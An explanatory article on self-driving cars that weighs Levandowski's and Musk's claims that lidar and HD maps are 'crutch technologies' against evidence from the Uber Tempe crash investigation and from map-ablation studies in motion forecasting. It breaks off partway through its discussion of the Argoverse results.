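# Lidar and HD maps as "crutch technologies" in self-driving cars: the criticism and the replies

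## What do lidar, HD maps and prediction each do in a self-driving car?

Most companies that carry passengers without a human driver use lidar and high-definition (HD) maps. Lidar measures the distance to surrounding surfaces by timing reflected laser pulses. An HD map is a stored map, accurate to centimetres, that records lanes, kerbs, signals and traffic rules. The car also needs prediction software, which forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Lidar and HD maps mostly describe the current state of the road, which is one reason some critics inside the industry have called them crutches.

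### One car at one junction

Suppose a driverless taxi is approaching a crossroads where it has right of way. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and another car is coming up the side street towards a stop sign. Waymo (2020), which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, divides the taxi's problem into four questions in its safety report: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? Engineers have traditionally written separate software for each question and passed the results down a chain. *3D Point Cloud Processing and Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the chain as sensing, localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control, with the map made in advance.

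**Sensing.** The taxi's lidar fires pulses of laser light and records how long each one takes to come back. Light travels at a known speed, so the delay gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

The division by two accounts for the pulse's round trip. If the echo from the side-street car arrives 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) after the pulse left, the light has travelled 60 metres, so the car is 30 metres away. For centimetre accuracy, the electronics must time the echo to within about 67 trillionths of a second.

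The lidar also records the direction of each pulse, so every echo fixes one point in three-dimensional space. It sends out millions of pulses a second all around the car, and the echoes build up a "point cloud", a set of measured points on nearby surfaces. Chen and colleagues explain that the cloud has gaps, because a sweep catches only the sides of objects that face the sensor and puts far more points on a near object than on a distant one. Lidar works at night because it emits its own light. Waymo (2026) also puts short-range units around its newest cars for situations where a few centimetres matter, such as an opening car door.

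Cameras record the colour and brightness of light, so they are the sensor for anything whose meaning depends on how it looks, such as a red signal, the wording on a sign or the flashing lights of a school bus. They don't measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from the image. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the delay of the echo and speed from the change in its frequency. It gives a coarser outline than lidar but keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo. The system went into driverless operation in February 2026.

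**Localisation.** The taxi now has to find its own position. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres and is less accurate among tall buildings, while a traffic lane is only three or four metres wide. Self-driving cars therefore usually match live sensor readings against the stored map. *Implementing a Cloud Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2017) describes a map whose bottom layer is a grid of cells about five centimetres square, each storing the height of the surface and how strongly it reflects laser light. Satellite positioning and motion sensors supply a first guess. Software then compares the latest lidar scan with the grid around that guess and picks the position where the two match best. Even a flat street can be matched, because lane paint reflects laser light more strongly than asphalt.

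Perception software finds the objects in the sensor data, classifies them as cars, cyclists, pedestrians and so on, and estimates the position, speed and heading of each. The map helps because points that match a stored surface probably belong to a wall or a kerb, and the rest probably belong to something that arrived after the map was made.

The taxi now has a good description of the current scene. The other car is 30 metres from the crossing point and moving at 40 kilometres an hour. If it holds that speed, it will get there in under three seconds.

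**Prediction.** Prediction software estimates what each road user will do next, such as whether a car approaching from a side street at 40 kilometres an hour will hold that speed. No sensor can measure this, so the software works out several possible paths from what each road user is, how it has been moving and how the road is laid out. The side-street car could stop, turn or drive straight through. A pedestrian is slower than a cyclist but can change direction more suddenly, so the two need different forecasts even from the same spot. Waymo (2020) describes a similar junction in a guide to its maps. The map records that the crossing car has a stop sign, so the software can recognise a car going too fast to stop as a danger. Without the stop sign, 40 kilometres an hour would look ordinary. Lidar contributes less directly, by measuring the other car's position and, over successive sweeps,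 its speed.

**Planning and control.** The planner uses these forecasts to choose a trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at each point along it. The taxi carries on if the other car is slowing and brakes if it is not. Good planning often means acting early. In an example from Waymo's safety report, the planner detects a closed lane ahead, predicts that the cyclist in that lane will move over, and slows to make room well before the cyclist does so. Control software then converts the trajectory into movements of the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle repeats continually as new sensor data come in.

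These steps are less separate than they used to be. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model whose parts the company trains together. One part merges camera, lidar and radar data over time. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. A final part uses both outputs to forecast what other road users will do, produce an HD map and generate trajectories for the car. Separate onboard software checks each trajectory. Prediction is still a distinct task in such a system, even when no separate program handles it, so one can still ask how much lidar and maps contribute to it.

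### What an HD map holds

An ordinary navigation map shows which roads connect, which is enough for a person who can see the lanes. According to *Maps for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025), an HD map adds the shape and width of every lane, the outlines of junctions and crossings, the position of each traffic light, and signs, kerbs, fences and poles. The details vary because map makers have never agreed on a common format. Another survey, *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (2023), sorts the contents into five layers by how often they change.

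| Layer | What it holds | Use at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial map beneath the others | A common frame of reference |
| Geometric | Raw measurements of the surroundings | Localisation |
| Semantic | Lane boundaries, junctions, stop signs, traffic lights | Knowledge that the side street has a stop sign |
| Priors | Typical behaviour, such as the order in which signals change and average waiting times | A better guess at when a queue will move |
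| Real-time | Current traffic information | Notice of a jam further on |

The links between items in an HD map matter as much as the items. In Chen, Luo and colleagues' scheme, each lane's entry identifies the lanes before it, after it and on either side, along with its stop line and the signal that governs it. Software can therefore look up where a car in a given lane may legally go next. A car in a left-turn lane has few legal moves, which leaves few paths worth considering when predicting what it will do.

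Some map entries record only legal rules. Waymo's guide mentions San Francisco's Safety Zones, where a driver may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 miles an hour unless signs permit it. Others record local knowledge, such as which roller shutters on a street are real driveways that a car might emerge from. To make a map, Waymo staff manually drive sensor-equipped cars down each street while the lidar records the scene. The company then adds lanes, signals and speed limits and tests the map before the fleet uses it.

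The car uses the map's geometric layer for localisation. The semantic and prior layers supply facts about the road that the car's sensors might miss or could not detect from where it is, including rules that no sign displays. A proposal to drive "without HD maps" can therefore mean dropping the dense geometry but keeping a lighter record of the lanes.

### Levels, operational design domains and geofences

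The standard vocabulary for automated driving comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sets out six levels from 0 to 5, according to who does which part of the driving. These three matter most here:

- **Level 2** is driver assistance. The system steers and controls speed at the same time, while a human watches the road, supervises the system and takes over whenever necessary. The human is still the driver.
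- **Level 4** is driving with no human fallback, within stated limits. The system does all the driving and also deals with its own failures, for instance by pulling over. Anyone on board is a passenger and may be asleep.
- **Level 5** removes the limits. The system can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in any conditions that a typically skilled human could manage. It may still stop for a flooded road, as a person would.

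At Level 3, between driver assistance and Level 4, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted.

SAE International warns against reading its automation levels as a ranking of technology. A level describes the role the manufacturer designed the system to perform, and no test can establish it conclusively. Driverless trains and shuttles at airports have been Level 4 for decades because they run on a fixed course behind barriers, but a Level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has a harder job.

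An airport shuttle differs from a car built for the open road in its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. These can include places, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has an ODD, and a Level 4 claim means little unless the reader knows the system's ODD. SAE International notes in a footnote that the limits may reflect business considerations, such as expected revenue, as well as technical ones.

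A geofence is the geographical boundary within which a system may drive, so it is part of an ODD. One example in J3016 is a commercial truck that collects parts from a geofenced sea port and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day, on specified roads. That description specifies where and when the truck drives, but not what equipment it uses. One company could build the truck with lidar and an HD map, another with cameras alone, and the geofence would be the same.

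The area where a self-driving car operates and the hardware it carries can change separately. People tend to treat geofencing, detailed maps and sensors as one thing because Waymo uses them together. Its software will not plan a route outside the geofenced area, which the company maps in detail beforehand. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved a wider operational design domain (ODD) in November 2025, covering more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. The same approval let Waymo use a new vehicle, the Ojai, in the territory it already served. The Ojai carries the sixth-generation sensors, with fewer than half as many cameras as the previous system, so two different sets of sensors could operate within one boundary.

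### Where the design came from

The combination of lidar and detailed maps took shape in a series of driverless-vehicle races run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The early races, called the Grand Challenge, took place in the desert with no other traffic. Chris Urmson, who was technical director of Carnegie Mellon University's team and later ran the technical side of Google's self-driving project, credits mapping for success there. He explains in the *Chris Urmson* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that a model of the ground detailed to about ten centimetres let the vehicle drive at speed, because its software could make assumptions about the terrain ahead.

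The lidars of the time were much weaker, and most scanned along a single line, so David Hall, an inventor who had entered the desert race, built a spinning unit with 64 lasers that scanned all the way around a vehicle. Route Fifty's *Engines of change* (2007) put its output at a million points a second, compared with 5,000 for earlier systems.

That sensor was ready for the Urban Challenge of November 2007, where vehicles had to drive 60 miles among other moving vehicles on a closed air force base in Victorville, California. Six finished, and Velodyne, Hall's company, says five of them carried its lidar. DARPA gave every team a map, and teams matched lidar or camera readings to a stored model of the course instead of relying on satellite positioning alone. In *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Urmson (2015) later named high-density lidar and further proof of the value of detailed maps as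 the key technical advances.

The software in the race already had to predict what other vehicles would do. A car at a junction might turn left, turn right or go straight on, and Urmson recalls that the maps helped the software to anticipate where other vehicles would go. His team handled prediction in what he calls "relatively naive ways", which were enough because the course was simple. It had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and barriers kept people away from the vehicles. Lidar and maps therefore proved effective in a race that required little prediction compared with driving on a city street.

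Google began its own programme in 2009 and used the same elements, with maps that now covered whole cities and a mix of lidar, cameras and radar. Within about five years, its cars had driven more than 700,000 miles on public roads. TomTom, a Dutch navigation company, released the first commercial HD map in 2015. In 2020, Chen, Liu and colleagues reported that the vast majority of companies and researchers in the field relied heavily on lidar.

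## What did Levandowski argue in 2018, and who agreed or objected?

In December 2018, Anthony Levandowski announced a new company, Pronto, in a Medium post titled *Pronto Means Ready*. He wrote that the industry had chased a "false dream" of going straight from manual to fully autonomous driving, and that it had relied on lidar and HD maps as "crutch technologies". He had helped build the kind of car he was criticizing. As a student, he led the team behind Ghostrider, a self-driving motorcycle that entered the DARPA desert races. Google hired him in 2007, and he worked there on Street View and then on the self-driving car project. He left in 2016 to found Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought within months. Waymo then sued Uber, accusing Levandowski of taking trade secrets about lidar. Uber fired him in 2017 and settled with Waymo early in 2018.

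### The argument and its premises

Electrek's *Anthony Levandowski’s new Pronto.ai startup has already autonomously driven 3099 miles* reproduces the core of the post, which has four premises:

1. There are no real autonomous vehicles, only demonstrations that keep growing more complex and expensive.
2. True Level 4 or Level 5 vehicles are many years away.
3. The obstacle is software that cannot predict the future. It is "nowhere close to matching the instincts of human drivers", which Levandowski considered the most important factor in road safety.
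4. Developers try to make up for weak prediction with more elaborate hardware. Lidar and HD maps describe the present moment superbly, but at a great cost in safety, scalability and robustness, and with little gain in predictive ability.

Levandowski concluded that a company should first build a "truly great level 2 system", which would work very well on many kinds of real roads and bring some of the benefits of automation years before driverless cars arrived.

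The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If poor prediction is what holds driverless cars back, measuring their current surroundings more precisely will not solve the problem. The fourth premise needs separate support. Lidar could be worth having even if software predicts poorly, because forecasting where a car will go starts with measuring where it is. The conclusion doesn't strictly need the fourth premise, since someone who favored lidar could also think driver assistance was the sensible first product. But price connects the premise to the conclusion, because a system cheap enough to sell to ordinary truck owners in 2018 could hardly include a robotaxi's sensors.

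Levandowski's first premise was close to right for public roads, though airport shuttles would count as "real" self-driving vehicles. Nuro, another company founded by former Google engineers, announced an unmanned delivery service on the same day, but staff in chase cars followed the vehicles and had some ability to take over or stop them. Waymo was the only company with permission to test in California without anyone in the driver's seat.

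Several of his claims are empirical, and evidence that has accumulated since can bear on them.

| Claim | What would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Level 4 is many years away | When a company first carries the public with nobody at the wheel, and over how large an area |
| Lidar and HD maps add little to prediction | Forecasting errors with and without them |
| They cost safety | Crashes and traffic violations that trace back to a wrong map or a lidar fault, set against those they prevent |
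| They cost scalability | Sensor prices, and the time and money that each new city takes |
| They cost robustness | What a car does when the road no longer matches its map |
| Level 2 first brings benefits sooner | Sales and crash records of assisted vehicles, and whether any of them later drive without a human |

Levandowski's claim about motive, that developers bought hardware to cover for weak software, is harder to test. Urmson remembers the reasoning differently. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the desert-race maps let his team "bound" the complexity of the driving problem. He was describing the same engineering choice, though not in reply to Levandowski.

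### Prediction, trucks and the price of lidar

Levandowski explained the argument more fully in interviews the following year, most clearly in FreightWaves' *Anthony Levandowski talks state of autonomous tech, his new startup Pronto*. He said cameras and other sensors already detected things very well, but no sensor "can tell you what's going to happen in two seconds". A driver can see the car in the next lane and still not know whether it is about to slow down or change lanes. Human drivers notice small cues in how a car moves before it changes lanes, and Pronto was training its software to recognise them.

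In the interview, he also explained why he applied the argument to trucks. A robotaxi at 20 miles an hour covers about 18 metres in two seconds, so it can often rely on strong sensors and stop when something appears. A truck at 62 miles an hour covers about 55 metres in the same time, weighs up to 80,000 pounds and cannot stop quickly, so it has to act on predictions. This is a good argument for better prediction on motorways, but it also partly supports the robotaxi companies, because a slow car in a city can get more out of an accurate picture of the present than a fast truck can. The Medium post dismissed lidar and maps without distinguishing between these two cases.

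He objected to lidar's cost and reliability. "If you're gonna have a Lidar, you're going to need to go driverless," he told Electrek, and he thought driverless vehicles were "really far away". He didn't spell out the economics, but drivers' pay makes up around 40 per cent of trucking costs, so an expensive sensor could pay for itself by removing the driver. A sensor that only assists the driver doesn't save that money.

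Levandowski criticized the "HD map craze" on the grounds that maps will always contain faults, because the world changes faster than people can map it. His example was an Uber test car that ran a red light in 2016, which he blamed on a crossing missing from its map. This was the most concrete reason he gave for thinking that crutch technologies reduce safety.

Levandowski told Jack Roberts (2019), in *Anthony Levandowski on the Future of Autonomous Trucks*, that he had assumed the truck industry would go straight to Level 4, but ten years of slow progress had changed his mind. Companies that had once predicted driverless cars within five years were, four years later, predicting that they would take another four.

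### The drive across America

Levandowski's main evidence was a trip in October 2018, when a modified Toyota Prius carried him 3,099 miles from the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco to the George Washington Bridge in New York in less than four days. Two earlier attempts had ended in Utah. He told the *Guardian*, whose report Electrek summarised, that the car used video cameras, computers and basic digital maps. He sat in the driver's seat throughout and, by his account, used the wheel and pedals only when he pulled over for fuel or a rest. He claimed the car would have done just as well with nobody in it.

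Levandowski's account later changed. In May 2019 he told Roberts that he had made no control inputs at all, "not for fuel stops or overnight stays, or anything", and that the car had used radar as well as cameras. His two accounts of the stops can't both be right, and Pronto's own claim supports the earlier one, because it made an exception for refuelling and rest breaks.

Pronto published a time-lapse video, and Levandowski said he had offered doubters the full recording, which runs to more than 50 hours.

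For KQED's *Anthony Levandowski*, a reporter at the San Francisco public broadcaster went through the video frame by frame and found that the Prius crossed the Golden Gate Bridge at 55 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Pronto's spokesman, Alan Dunton, said the car was keeping up with traffic and that going slower would have broken the law. A California Highway Patrol officer disagreed: "They could be pulled over for speeding at that point."

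The car had trouble merging. About 40 minutes into the trip, the Prius climbed a slip road in Vallejo, reached 72 miles an hour and stayed in its lane until the lane ended. By then it was behind a much slower dump truck, and it braked to 17 miles an hour on the freeway. Later it entered the left lane in the foothills of the Sierra Nevada and stayed there across the mountains and past Reno, while faster vehicles overtook on the right. Dunton said the team had chosen this to reduce the number of merges and improve the odds of finishing. When the *Guardian*'s Mark Harris rode along for 48 miles, he found the system safe and competent, but Levandowski had to take over once when it failed to merge into busy traffic.

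Merging depends largely on prediction, because the driver has to judge whether the car behind will leave a gap and whether the truck in front will speed up. So the Prius struggled with the skill that Levandowski said the rest of the industry lacked. The drive is decent evidence that a car without lidar or HD maps could travel a very long distance with a human supervising. It gives little reason to think Pronto was better than others at prediction, and one success in three attempts doesn't establish reliability.

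Observers doubted it for other reasons too. Missy Cummings, who directed Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory, told the *Guardian* that Levandowski's job was to make claims "at the edge of what his technology is capable of". Mike Brown's *Shunned by Silicon Valley, Anthony Levandowski Eyes the Trucking Industry* reports that a critic at Gizmodo called the trip a "stunt". Levandowski himself gave Brown a better objection: counting miles proves little, because a trillion miles on empty roads in Arizona or Texas would not prepare a car for traffic in Los Angeles. He was talking about rivals' totals, but the point applies equally to open highway between San Francisco and New York.

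### Copilot

Pronto's product, Copilot, was much less ambitious than the drive. It was a $4,999 Level 2 kit for Class 8 trucks, the heaviest category on American roads. According to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Truck Startup Pronto Pursues Gradual Path to Automation*, technicians fitted cameras and radar to an existing truck, put a computer in the cab, and added a steering column with an electric motor and a second braking system alongside the original. If both systems braked at once, the stronger braking took effect. The truck needed an automated or automatic gearbox.

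Another camera watched the driver, and the system warned anyone who looked away for too long. Pronto said it would pull the truck over and stop if the driver did not respond. Levandowski said this monitoring was as important as the self-driving. The first version would not be able to repeat the cross-country trip. Autonocast's *Looking Back At 2016, Plus Hotz On Pronto* (2018) adds that Pronto had apparently built its technology at least partly on open-source software by George Hotz, a developer of driver-assistance systems.

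Copilot suited the argument because it left the hardest part of prediction to the driver, who could notice that a car was about to cut in and brake early, whether or not the software had noticed. Levandowski told Brown that he would rather have 100,000 Level 2 systems in use than five Level 4 systems that only half worked. He expected the assisted trucks to be worth using immediately and to gain higher levels of automation over time.

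This plan leaves the hard part to the driver, who has to stay alert. In *Anthony Levandowski, Jiajun Zhu and Dave Furguson, all formerly of Google Car*, Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars who knew Levandowski well, had no doubt that a camera-based autopilot was technically feasible. He was less sure whether drivers would stay alert or grow complacent, and thought there was not yet enough evidence to tell. After using driver assistance for a while, he had to remind himself that braking was his job again. Levandowski told Roberts that Pronto had not seen this problem in professional drivers, who understood that they were still at work, but he added that it was early.

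### Musk's argument from vision

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, had used the word "crutch" ten months before Levandowski did. Tesla Motors Club's *Tesla Says This is the Year for a Coast-to-Coast Autonomous Drive* (2018) quotes at length from his February 2018 earnings call. Musk argued that people built roads for eyes, since signs, signals and lane markings all work by reflected or emitted visible light. A self-driving car therefore has to become extremely good at recognising images, which lidar can't do because it cannot read signs. He asked what the point of lidar would be once a car could recognise images that well.

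Musk added that lidar would leave companies stuck at a "local maximum", a term from optimisation. A walker who only steps uphill may end up on top of a small hill, and must go down before climbing a higher one. In his account, lidar makes early progress easy, so a company that uses it puts off the harder work on vision and later struggles to start again.

Musk accepted some sensors that emit their own signal, and favoured radar because it works in bad weather. He also said that lidar emits light at 400 to 700 nanometres, the visible range that cameras already cover, but car lidars generally use infrared. His broader complaint, that bad weather hampers lidar much as it does cameras, doesn't depend on the exact wavelength.

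Musk was blunter by Tesla's Autonomy Day for investors in April 2019. "Anyone relying on lidar is doomed," he said, according to *Tesla touts lidar-free autonomy* (2019), and he rejected it even as a backup. He had no general objection to lidar, which his rocket company SpaceX used to dock spacecraft, but he thought it worthless in cars "once you've solved vision". He called high-precision maps a "really bad idea" that made a system "extremely brittle", according to 9to5Google's *Elon Musk criticizes LIDAR & HD mapping from Waymo, self-driving competitors*. Tesla had briefly tried precise lane maps and abandoned them.

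Musk and Levandowski both rejected lidar and HD maps, but they disagreed about what self-driving cars still lacked. Levandowski thought detection worked well and prediction did not. Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's autonomy work, told the same investors that the core problem its chips were solving was "a visual recognition problem". Tesla also worked on prediction, and Karpathy described a neural network that learned to anticipate vehicles cutting into the car's lane. But Tesla's case against lidar rested on vision, so Musk is wrong if lidar keeps detecting things that very good camera software misses. Levandowski's fourth premise fails if lidar or maps make forecasts substantially better, however good the cameras are.

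Musk and Levandowski also disagreed about timing. Musk expected Tesla robotaxis with nobody in them in 2020, New Atlas reported. Levandowski, asked when anyone would perfect driverless cars, said that "no one knows".

Musk had promised a cross-country drive by the end of 2017. On the February 2018 call, he said Tesla could have done it, but only with specialised code that worked on one route. It is fair to hold the Prius to the same standard, because Pronto's team had set it to avoid merges.

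### Replies from users of lidar and maps

Some of lidar's defenders accepted the word "crutch". LIDAR Magazine's *Elon Musk is Right—Lidar is a Crutch* (2019) agreed that lidar is a crutch, as contact lenses are for the eyes, but pointed out that crutches help people do things. It allowed that cameras and radar might be enough one day. Templeton's *Elon Musk's war on LIDAR* (2019) similarly described the quarrel as a bet on timing, in which lidar could be temporary and still be the right choice. Tesla thought a self-driving car needed superb computer vision and that lidar would be wasted money once it had that. Most other teams thought they could get a working robotaxi sooner by combining less perfect vision with lidar's reliable data.

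In another reply, *Tesla's Autonomy Day Presentation Leaves Biggest Questions Unanswered*, Edward Niedermeyer (2019) argued that getting a car to drive itself is relatively easy and showing that it is safe enough is hard. Cameras alone might deliver the basic function, but as testing turns up harder scenes, each additional sensor lets the software be surer of what it is seeing, which improves prediction and planning. This argument applies to Levandowski as much as to Musk. If lidar's main value lies in making rare errors rarer, then its small contribution to forecasting is a weak reason to drop it from a car with no driver, but a much better reason to drop it from a truck whose driver is still watching.

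Waymo disputed the premise about prediction, saying its lidar was detailed enough to show which way a pedestrian was facing, which helped it predict where that person would walk next. 9to5Google noted that Waymo had also cut the cost of a lidar unit from $75,000 in 2009 to $7,500. That weakens arguments that treat the price as fixed, although one unit still cost more than a whole Copilot kit.

Templeton replied in *Tesla also dismisses high-precision maps, again in disagreement with most teams* (2019) that any car able to drive without a map can also make one, and that it would be foolish to throw that map away. In the comments he gave examples of how the map helps. If it holds the shape of the road surface, the car can tell that a puddle three metres long at a known spot must be about ten centimetres deep. If it holds the lane layout, the car won't mistake the painted wedge at an exit for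 a new lane. To the complaint that maps go out of date, he replied that a detailed map lets the car detect where the world has changed, because the sensor data no longer match the map there. A commenter objected that rain, glare or a reflection can also cause a mismatch, so the software has to work out whether the map or the sensors are wrong.

### Levandowski's own stake

Levandowski's history made his change of mind both striking and easy to distrust. He had spent six years on lidar, by Templeton's count. In September 2016, while at Uber, he texted its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that they should start challenging Musk's claims about lidar in Teslas. Two years later he agreed with Musk. In between, according to CCJ's *Google, Otto and Uber expat Levandowski discusses his latest autonomous venture* (2019), a federal judge ordered him to stop working with lidar while the Waymo case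 went on. Templeton thought his reputation would make it hard for him to sell to large carmakers or raise money from big investors, so a cheap add-on for truckers was one of the few products open to him. A company in that position had a strong incentive to describe lidar as unnecessary.

That may explain why he made the argument when he did, but it isn't evidence about whether lidar improves a forecast or how often a map is wrong. His years of work on lidar aren't evidence about those questions either, though they make it unlikely that he misunderstood the sensor. Other companies in the debate also had commercial interests. Waymo began selling its lidar to robotics and security companies in 2019, and Tesla had been telling buyers since October 2016 that its cars, which had no lidar, had all the hardware they would need to drive themselves.

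## Do lidar and HD maps help a car predict what others will do?

Engineers can test Levandowski's claim about prediction, whatever his reasons for making it. Investigators of a fatal crash in 2018 found that the car detected a person in good time but predicted her path incorrectly. Researchers have also measured how much forecasts change when they remove the map or add lidar data.

### The crash in Tempe

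On the night of 18 March 2018, nine months before Levandowski's post, a test car from his former employer, Uber, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself with an Uber employee at the wheel to supervise. It had a Velodyne lidar with a range of more than 100 metres, eight radars, eleven cameras and an HD map of the route, which Uber's test fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

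In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None that met the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Standing still |
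| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

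The software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer room. It then delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The supervisor had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

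The software predicted each object's path from a goal and a tracking history, which was a list of places where the object had already been. The goal depended on the object's label. The software gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of following that lane, but it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and handled the object as if it had just appeared, so each new label made it treat the woman as stationary again. Once a label had lasted a few tenths of a second, the software predicted that she would move along the lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do.

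Even if the software had labelled her a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It gave pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still forecast a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled her one. Uber had reason to know that the crosswalk assumption was wrong. Its operators told investigators that they sometimes met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered it.

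The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. Uber capped the car's braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Under those limits, a car at 44 miles an hour needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The lidar detected her about three seconds before the last point at which the car could have stopped, but at that point the software was still predicting a bicycle riding along the next lane.

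This supports Levandowski's view that software was the weak part. Uber later ran the same recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software, which kept an object's past positions when the label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the newer version recognised her as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. However, Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong in the case they were testing.

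The crash is weaker evidence that lidar adds little. Levandowski said sensors already detected things very well, but here the software detected an object and failed to recognise what it was, which is a fault in perception as well as prediction. The lidar also seems to have given more warning than the cameras. In the video from the car's forward cameras, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited at the same hour found the road considerably brighter than it looks in the video, so a better camera might have picked her up sooner.

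The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. One of those practices was switching off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which relied on radar and a camera, whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British track test with a real car and a moving dummy also ended in either no collision or a much slower one. These results give some support to Levandowski's other proposal, that companies should perfect driver assistance first.

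### How far measurement can take a forecast

The simplest forecast assumes that a road user will keep its present speed:

future position = current position + speed × time

If a car's measurement of another vehicle's speed is wrong by 0.5 metres a second, its forecast of that vehicle's position will be wrong by 1 metre after two seconds and by 2.5 metres, most of the width of a lane, after five. An error of that size arises easily. If the software calculates speed from two position readings taken 0.2 seconds apart, one 5 centimetres short and the other 5 centimetres long, the speed will be wrong by 0.5 metres a second. If the readings were each wrong by 25 centimetres instead, the speed would be wrong by 2.5 metres a second. Real software does better by averaging many readings, but more accurate distances still give more accurate speeds and therefore better short forecasts.

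Now suppose that the speed is exactly right, but the other driver starts to brake gently, slowing by 2 metres per second every second. The constant-speed forecast is then wrong by

½ × 2 × time²

which comes to 25 centimetres after half a second, 4 metres after two seconds and 25 metres after five. The speed error in the first example also produces 25 centimetres after half a second. From then on, the driver's decision matters more than the measurement, and after five seconds it matters ten times as much.

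Knowing the position of a pedestrian at a kerb to the millimetre does not help a car predict whether she will wait or walk out. If she walks out at about 1.4 metres a second, she will be 7 metres from the kerb after five seconds. A forecast that averages the two outcomes puts her 3.5 metres into the road, which is wrong by 3.5 metres whatever she does.

Facts about the present would help a car predict what a pedestrian will do, such as whether she is looking at the traffic or has begun to lean forward. A good sensor might pick these up, and a map might show that she is standing at a crossing. Levandowski's distinction between describing the present and predicting the future is therefore less sharp than it sounds, because much of the evidence for what people will do is already visible.

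### How researchers score a forecast

To test forecasting software, researchers give it the first part of a recorded track and compare its prediction with the rest. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over all the time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (distance at step 1 + distance at step 2 + … + distance at step T) / T

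FDE = distance at step T

In the example of the mismeasured speed, one reading a second for five seconds gives distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 metres, so the ADE is 1.5 metres and the FDE is 2.5 metres.

Because a road user may have several plausible futures, software usually makes several guesses, often six, and researchers score only the closest, using measures called minADE and minFDE. These scores can overstate how well the software predicts. If it guesses both that the pedestrian at the kerb will wait and that she will cross, its minimum error will be close to zero, even though it has not predicted which she will do. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found that minADE kept improving as they allowed more guesses, so they added mean average precision, which penalises confident wrong guesses. Researchers also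 report the miss rate, the share of cases in which no guess comes close enough to what happened.

### Taking the map away

For *Argoverse* (2019), Chang, Lambert and colleagues made detailed lane maps of parts of Miami and Pittsburgh. From 1,006 hours of recorded driving, they picked 324,557 short sequences in which a vehicle did something worth predicting, such as turning, changing lanes or moving through dense traffic. The software forecast three seconds of movement from the previous two.

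When making a single prediction, a neural network without map data had an average error of 2.15 metres. A version that used lane centrelines had a larger error, 2.92 metres, probably because it tied each prediction to a centreline and people do not drive exactly along those. A simpler method made six predictions from the past tracks that most resembled the current one. Using the map to discard predictions that left the road cut this method's average error only from 1.71 to 1.68 metres, but raised the share of predictions that stayed on the road from 87 to 94 per cent.

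In their conference abstract, Chang and colleagues wrote that lane-level maps "substantially" reduce prediction error. Their three-second results support only the narrower claim that the map made forecasts more plausible, as it hardly changed how far off they were. They also pointed out that a map-based method beat a neural network that had no map, but they had allowed the map-based method six guesses and the network only one.

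The map helped more clearly at an earlier step, when the software was working out what other vehicles were doing. Errors at this step matter because a forecast that starts in the wrong direction quickly becomes inaccurate. For vehicles up to 50 metres away, the software's estimate of a vehicle's heading was off by 27.7 degrees on average without the map's lane directions and by 13.5 degrees with them.

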